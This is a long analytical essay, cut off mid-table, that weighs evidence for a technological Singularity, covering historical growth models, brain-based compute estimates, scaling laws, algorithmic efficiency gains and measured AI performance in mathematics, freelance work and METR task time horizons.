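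Kremer tested this with a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have ended up with better technology. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa were ahead, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, as predicted. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the proposed cause, although there were only four regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

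Kremer's model doesn't predict an infinite population because it allows for people having fewer children once they are rich. Some supporters of the Singularity argue that AI could make growth accelerate again. Rich societies no longer turn extra output into more people, but they could use it to build computers, and growth could speed up if those computers did research. The long-run data would then have some relevance to AI, provided that machines can take the place of researchers.

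David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of this kind to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, adding random shocks. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. However, the world economy had grown more slowly in recent decades than the model predicted, much as population growth had begun to fall behind von Foerster's curve in the 1970s. An earlier extrapolation of this sort has already failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that extrapolating world output from the years 1 to 1973 would have put infinite output on July 23, 2005, a year in which the world economy grew by about 4 percent.

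The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of eras, each with steady exponential growth. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's model doesn't require growth to keep accelerating between transitions, so slow growth today isn't evidence against it. But its prediction of a third transition is based on only two earlier ones.

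All these models also rely on weak data. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so economic historians estimate it largely by multiplying a guess at population by an income close to subsistence. For most of the period, the output figures therefore track the population figures and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching acceleration in more recent and reliable data. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) examines how easily information technology can replace other goods and workers. If the price of computing halves and firms buy two and a half times as much of it, they spend 25 percent more on computing, and it becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less, and overall growth depends increasingly on whatever computers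 can't do.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers shift from one input to another when the inputs' relative price changes by one percent. If the elasticity stays above 1, a fast-improving technology can gradually come to make up most of the economy and raise its growth rate. If it is below 1, the slowly improving parts of the economy hold growth back.

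Nordhaus found that consumers had not shifted their spending towards goods whose prices fell fastest, which suggests an elasticity of no more than 1. On the production side, he reasoned that as a singularity approached, productivity should grow ever faster and income should move from workers to owners of capital such as machines and software.

Growth in output per hour in US businesses outside farming fell from about 2.8 percent a year between 1947 and 1973 to about 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Capital's share of income rose, as the share going to workers in those businesses fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in the early 2010s. But even when Nordhaus extended the trends that pointed towards a singularity, the date was around 2100 or later, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

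The fall in workers' share of income is weak evidence for a singularity, because competition from cheaper labour abroad and the growing market power of large firms could also explain it. The productivity test is stronger, but it would give little warning of an intelligence explosion, because AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce and could speed up a great deal before national statistics showed it. Nordhaus's results count mainly against the claim that information technology was already accelerating the whole economy.

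### Why early data cannot tell the curves apart

In *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model*, Zaccone (2025) shows that exponential, S-shaped and hyperbolic growth are all special cases of one equation.

Yakovenko writes the equations for an S-curve and for one kind of accelerating curve so that they differ only in a plus or minus sign. If something starts out growing at 10 percent a year, and M is the size at which the S-curve levels off, the growth rates are as follows:

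| Current size as a share of M | S-curve: 10% × (1 − share) | Exponential | Accelerating: 10% × (1 + share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 15% |

In the top row, one process will stop after growing another hundredfold and another will grow toward infinity, but their growth rates differ by only a fifth of a percentage point. Few real measurements are precise enough to detect that difference. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of yearly growth in chip performance per dollar has a range of 30 percentage points.

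Even when data clearly show acceleration, they may not fix a date. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with curves that reached infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Slight differences in the shape of the curves produced this twenty-year range. According to Yakovenko, the exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and the differences were too small for the data to distinguish the curves from a simple hyperbola.

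More measurements of the same kind help only slowly, because the curves don't separate clearly until the quantity is a good part of the way to M. Knowing the mechanism can help much earlier. When bacteria fill only 1 percent of a dish, a biologist can estimate where their growth will stop by measuring how much food the dish contains and how much each bacterium needs. She could learn almost nothing about that limit from counts of the bacteria alone.

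## Whether more computing power brings more intelligence

For decades, supporters of the Singularity used hardware trends to forecast machine intelligence by comparing computers with the human brain, the only known example of human-level intelligence.

### The brain as a yardstick

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion. He calculated that the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each one, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

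In 1999 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared several methods. One multiplies the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross the brain's connections each second by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to do what the brain does, with less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

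The estimates differ by many powers of ten, but exponential growth covers such differences in decades or less. If compute per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, it rises tenfold in less than six years, so the gap between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Carlsmith's upper figure of 10²¹ is about 40 years of growth. An error of that size would make a forecast for a particular decade useless, but it matters less for a claim about a century.

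A computer as fast as the brain also needs the right software to be intelligent. A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2005, and another reached 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011, but nobody had a program that would make either as intelligent as a small child. Carlsmith's conclusion depended on having the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends heavily on comparing the calculating power of computers with that of the brain. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, the same number that 10 billion human brains would perform at 10¹⁶ each. If people then spent $1 trillion a year on such machines, the machines bought each year would have a billion times the calculating power of all human brains combined. Kurzweil described this as a billion times more intelligence, but intelligence need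 not increase in proportion to calculating power.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, who was also at Open Philanthropy at the time, tried to fill part of this gap in 2020. Training a modern AI system takes far more compute than running it, so she estimated the compute needed for training. She forecast "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

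Cotra based her estimates on several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. One assumes that a machine could learn what an adult knows with roughly as much compute as a brain uses in 30 years. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ operations. The anchor at the other extreme is the total performed by all nervous systems over the history of evolution, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave about two thirds of the weight to anchors between these extremes, which assume that a neural network of roughly the brain's size learns about as efficiently as networks did at the time. These intermediate anchors differ in how long the network must work on a task before it gets feedback on how well it did.

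She then asked when someone could afford that much compute. She assumed its price would halve about every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of US economic output. She put the median date at about 2050 and the chance by 2100 at roughly 80 percent.

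In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI would only have to automate AI research to set off the other changes, a less demanding requirement than her earlier one. She had also become more willing to believe that systems could acquire useful skills without training on very long tasks.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains, evolution and neural networks use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating another. The lowest anchor, 10²⁴ operations, supports him, because the largest training runs had passed it by 2022 with results that were far from transformative. Cotra had expected this anchor to be too low and gave it little weight, but the highest is 10¹⁷ times larger, so her dates depend mostly on which anchors she trusted. She also underestimated how quickly better methods would reduce the compute required,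 which later studies found was falling several times as fast as she had assumed. She made her forecast in 2020, before many of its inputs had been measured, and it is best read as careful conditional reasoning.

### The objection about software

In 2022 Bringsjord told Mind Matters News that predictions based on computing speed reflect "some kind of hardware fetish". He thinks finding the right process to run is harder. Chalmers had made a similar point in 2010, writing that the biggest bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

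Thorstad bases his version of the objection on the growth of hardware capacity, which increases about 33 million times over fifty years if it doubles every two years. If intelligence grew in proportion, machines would have become 33 million times as intelligent over that period. Thorstad asks what definition of "intelligence" would make this true and also support the conclusions that advocates of the Singularity want to draw. One definition he suggests is the AI researcher François Chollet's, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills from a given amount of experience. Faster chips did not by themselves improve this efficiency at all over those fifty years.

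In 2022 the economist Neil Thompson and two colleagues measured how much computing power had contributed to progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. It explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field, but it had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains.

Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. If a program gains 400 points each time its compute rises by a certain factor, its rating improves linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise tenfold each time. Chalmers's claim about proportional gains in intelligence has the same ambiguity.

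Thorstad's objection refutes the idea that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. It is a weaker objection to the claim that machines will reach and pass human level, because that is a fixed threshold, and poor returns would only mean that reaching it takes more doublings of computing power. The returns matter much more for whether self-improvement accelerates.

### Scaling laws

Bringsjord said that people would have to find the program themselves. The modern reply is that developers can use compute to search for it, through machine learning. Bringsjord described this reply himself but didn't believe it. He said machine learning entranced people because it seemed to spare them from describing a problem and its solution precisely enough to write a program, and he predicted that it would reach a dead end. Developers have instead kept getting more able systems out of it, and in one respect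 the improvement is very regular.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Developers measure its errors with a number called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The model's overall loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test set.

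In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the loss falls as a power of the compute used in training. This means that multiplying compute by a given factor always reduces the loss in the same proportion. The pattern held over more than seven powers of ten. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a fuller formula:

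loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The 1.69 is a minimum that no amount of compute can lower, because people's next words are partly unpredictable.

The table applies the formula to models of four sizes. The second row is close to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team trained to test their results.

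| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible part of a model's loss. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, including a minimum loss of 1.82, so the exact values are only illustrative. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

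Scaling laws are a much better basis for forecasting than a comparison with the brain, because researchers measured how the loss changed as they added compute. But they are still empirical patterns, and Genewein and colleagues call them highly predictive only over a limited range, noting that simple ones sometimes break down. The training run in the bottom row would also need 140 trillion tokens, which is almost half of all the public text people have written, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

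### What prediction error leaves out

A lower loss matters here only if it brings more ability. We have good reason to expect that it does, since a model that can follow a proof will be better at predicting its last line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's intelligence comes mainly from training better predictors, and that other methods then harness it. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company published its own models' losses with his essay.

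According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are far below those in the table because OpenAI tested its models on computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. They mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent. Nobody could have guessed from these percentages that one belonged to a chatbot from 2023 and the other to a system that advances mathematics. Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can therefore forecast the loss of a bigger model quite well without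 knowing whether that model will reach human level.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison by Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses and rising scores.

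Kaplan says that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would have a very high loss on ordinary text.

Some people concluded from AI progress between 2023 and 2025 that scaling had stopped working. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) observed that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had the largest pretraining runs then known, didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute, though it added that GPT-4.5's reinforcement learning probably wasn't very effective. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came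 almost entirely from later stages of training.

Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the effect of bigger models from that of better methods. He also mentions the amount of code in the training data as a source of gains, which would particularly help on a test made of code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI had changed how its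 models divide text into tokens, which can alter the score.

### Gains from better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find a way to reach the same result with less compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to data on 231 models. They added a term for each model's publication date to measure whether later models needed fewer parameters and less data to reach the same loss. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

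In 2025 Ho and another team estimated software progress at about sixfold a year by measuring models' performance on benchmarks instead of their loss. They placed many models on a single scale, worked out how much of the rise came from additional training compute, and attributed the rest to better software, according to Epoch AI's *Capabilities index*. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in the software estimate, and outsiders have to guess those figures because developers usually keep them secret.

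Some estimates of yearly algorithmic progress are higher. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests sixtyfold, but a commenter objected that this came mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less.

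Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of this compute were typically too high. If so, outsiders who used those estimates credited compute too much and algorithms too little.

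Kaplan can see data that outsiders can't, and disclosing it had a commercial cost. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

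The two halves of Kaplan's statement are compatible if developers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms, or to benefit from them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested how much compute various improvements save at different scales. The largest saving came from replacing the LSTM, a network design that processes words one after another, with the Transformer, a 2017 design that processes all the words in a passage at once. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the switch cut the compute needed about 6-fold in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold in runs of 10¹⁷. Another gain came from replacing Kaplan's 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and data with Hoffmann's. The two methods do about equally well at 10²⁰ operations, but Hoffmann's is at least ten times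 as efficient in the largest runs.

*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that these two changes account for 91 percent of the total gain when the researchers extrapolate to the large training runs of 2025. Most of the other improvements they tested were small and helped about equally at every scale. Their gains also overlapped. One set of changes to the Transformer would have cut the computing power needed 3.5-fold if the separate gains had multiplied, but the actual reduction was only 1.3-fold.

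Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold. The table gives these and other estimates as yearly rates.

| What researchers measured | Period | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 231 language models | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ability on combined benchmarks | recent models | about 6-fold |
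| Efficiency at pretraining, with training runs growing | 2017–2025 | 3.5-fold |
| Efficiency at pretraining, with runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations | 2017–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |

The last row comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which reports that this time fell 700-fold in seven years. GPT-2 is small by today's standards, so researchers can make large gains without ever-larger training runs.

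Davidson thinks scale makes less difference to the estimates that AI companies use. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the true gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. The correction is small because training runs grow only a few times larger in a year. Over eight years, though, the gap between 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold annual gains would compound to a factor of ten.

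Researchers also need compute to discover new methods. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies often spend a large part of their compute on experiments, and that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute. A method that helps only in large runs is hard to notice in small ones. Forethought observes that in 2026 even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it, but at the scale of 10¹⁵ operations they might have missed it.

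Nobody has comparable measurements for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably needs a model that is already fairly capable, because training can only strengthen successes that occur. In a hundred attempts, a model that solves a type of problem once in ten tries will produce about ten successes, while one that solves it once in a million tries will almost certainly produce none. Forethought cites work in which small models stopped improving under reinforcement learning much earlier than larger ones, but finds no conclusive evidence about how the gains depend on scale.

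The case for more capable machines therefore depends less directly on hardware than it did for Moravec. Chip speed is no longer a proxy for intelligence, but cheap compute has made possible the training runs and experiments that produced better methods. It isn't clear what happens when growth in compute slows. Forethought argues that the evidence could support either faster or slower progress. Progress at fixed compute has been slower than the headline figures, which is a reason to expect less of it. But if each new scale of compute makes its own improvements possible, today's scale may offer more of them than past scales did.

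Limits on money and electricity will probably slow the growth of compute long before a century is over, so progress at fixed compute matters most for the later decades. Most of the 155-fold gain at fixed compute came from a single invention, the Transformer. Judging by its advantage at smaller scales, it would account for about 60-fold at 10¹⁸ operations, leaving less than threefold for everything else over eight years. However, that remainder excludes reinforcement learning and comes from a period when people did nearly all the research.

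## How far machines have been observed to match people

Developers can predict a larger model's loss quite well, but they can't infer its abilities from the loss. To learn whether a machine matches people, researchers have to give both the same work and compare the results. In 2012 Bringsjord and his colleagues found no observable evidence of this kind for a Singularity. There is now a lot of it, but it varies greatly between kinds of work.

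### Mathematics

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best AI system solved about 5 percent of Tier 4, the hardest level, when it launched in July 2025. That summer, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

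The people who set such problems already know the answers, so a perfect score shows at most that a machine has matched them. Open problems are a stricter test. djbinder ranked them by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which a fast machine could find by searching, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results that people found over the past decade.

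In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs. A well-chosen square grid gives slightly more, and Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, for any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below n raised to that power once n was large enough. The disproof means that for some such power, arbitrarily large sets of points exceed the limit.

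The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread out very regularly. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating their number is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis on November 20, 2026, with help from internal Claude models. Because this was joint work, it is weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a machine can do alone.

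*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them on October 6, 2026. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model therefore produced no result on about nine problems in ten, but people had failed to solve any of the 4,000, and no mathematician knows enough fields to attempt so many.

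Counting solved problems doesn't show how much the solutions are worth. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude metric, and compares it to computer security, where databases of known software flaws have recently grown much faster than databases of the flaws that attackers exploit. The number of proved theorems could similarly be growing faster than the number of important ones, although the best-known problems are the ones mathematicians most wanted to solve.

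In his 2022 interview with Mind Matters News, Bringsjord listed things that machines could not do. Besides the short story and the contributions to mathematics, he included a puzzle: if Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number, and why? He gave a machine "no chance" of answering it. The answer is nine, because the seventh prime is 17 and they already have eight. An ordinary chatbot can now solve and explain such puzzles.

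Bringsjord also said that he would not count chess, because a fixed procedure solves it completely, whereas most of the work people admire has no known procedure of that kind. Open mathematical problems have no known practical procedure either, or they would not have stayed open. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

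Bringsjord argued that after enough failures, researchers should infer a fundamental barrier between machines and minds. By the same reasoning, a run of successes on the tasks he chose counts against such a barrier. Such successes aren't evidence about consciousness, his other main example, because no test score shows whether a machine feels anything.

### Paid work

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

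By then AI systems had already won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. A person who could win gold there would usually manage an ordinary freelance project after some training. Success at difficult mathematics is much weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

A freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a finished product, while an employee has to work out much of what the employer needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard it expects of its employees. One research group's tasks are a small sample, but human-level AI ought to pass such a test.

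### How long a task AI agents can finish

A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

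METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead.
2. It runs the AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
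3. It fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. If it has even odds on a four-hour task, it has odds of 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. Its 50 percent horizon is four hours, and its 80 percent horizon is one hour.

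Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025. It was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

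The last two figures are very rough. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's collection had only 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model fails so few tasks, its limit is hard to estimate. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

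Taken at face value, the rise from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview means that the horizon doubled every two and a half months. Even the bottom of Mythos Preview's range would mean a doubling time of just under four months, which is faster than the long-run trend. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The apparent speed-up came later, at horizon lengths where the measurements are weakest.

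In November 2026 METR published new measurements that used longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe them as evidence of rapid improvement that is getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

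The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The trend would change only if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. This could happen if METR's best professionals tended to work on the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

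It is less clear that the horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Leading models in September 2026 had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, according to an estimate based on their scores on other benchmarks. Naam puts this at 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, which would then be about 12 minutes. The gap is smaller when the estimates are for the same models, at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

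Part of the gap probably arises because the two scales time different people. METR times professionals who know as little about a task as a new employee would, while the other scale times a company's own staff, who know its code. A repair that takes an experienced engineer half an hour and a newcomer most of a day would count as a long task on METR's scale and a short one on the other. An 80 percent standard is also hard to meet if people sometimes give agents impossible tasks. If one task in five were impossible, a perfect agent would barely meet it.

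But METR's tasks are also easier in some ways than real work. They are self-contained, with goals clear enough for a computer to check whether the agent has succeeded, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They pass 79 percent of tasks that involve checking on training runs but only 25 percent of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of trained models, a difference that a single time horizon for "AI research" would hide.

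### Work that needs judgment

AI systems have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. In those fields developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge scale, because a program can reward each success. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Mythos 5 had shown the same weakness in June on an open-ended research task, where it chose poor measures of success and gave priority to the wrong information. METR (2026) also tried it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were too easy to set an upper limit on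 its abilities. In November METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Judgment is also hard to measure. A test might ask a model to pick the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs, then compare its choices with those of experts. About 95 percent of the time, guessing would give a score between about 40 and 60 percent, so a model that scored 58 percent would be hard to distinguish from one that guessed. Even a score clearly below what people achieve would show only that the model agreed with the experts less often than people do. A model with better judgment than the experts would also sometimes disagree with them, and it could take years of research to show which proposals were really better.

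Machines have passed people at some kinds of intellectual work before matching them at others. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at all of them, and no existing system does. Chalmers's sequence begins with a machine about as intelligent as a person overall, but today's systems can't be placed at a single point on that scale. A list of superhuman results therefore can't show that machines have reached human level in general. Machines' remaining weaknesses don't rule out an intelligence explosion, though, because a machine might be able to improve AI without being good at everything.

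### Different scales for the same progress

How fast a machine seems to improve depends on the scale used, as with chess ratings. If the share of freelance projects on which the best agent matches a professional rose from 2 to 30 percent, the success rate would grow fifteenfold, but the failure rate would fall by less than a third, from 98 to 70 percent.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units. One more point on a benchmark may be a small improvement at one part of the scale and an enormous one at another, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Without equal units, Lewis argues, nobody can say whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially or levelling off.

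The problem also affects mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, which usually treat an AI system's ability as a single number. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* of the "extremely thorny issues of how to measure intelligence" and notes that recent models often avoid them by tracking how efficiently AI systems use compute.

Reliability is a good example. Suppose three models, released a year apart, each have a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in an hour of work.

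| Model | Chance of getting through an hour | Fatal mistakes in 1,000 one-hour tasks | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 100 | 6.6 hours |
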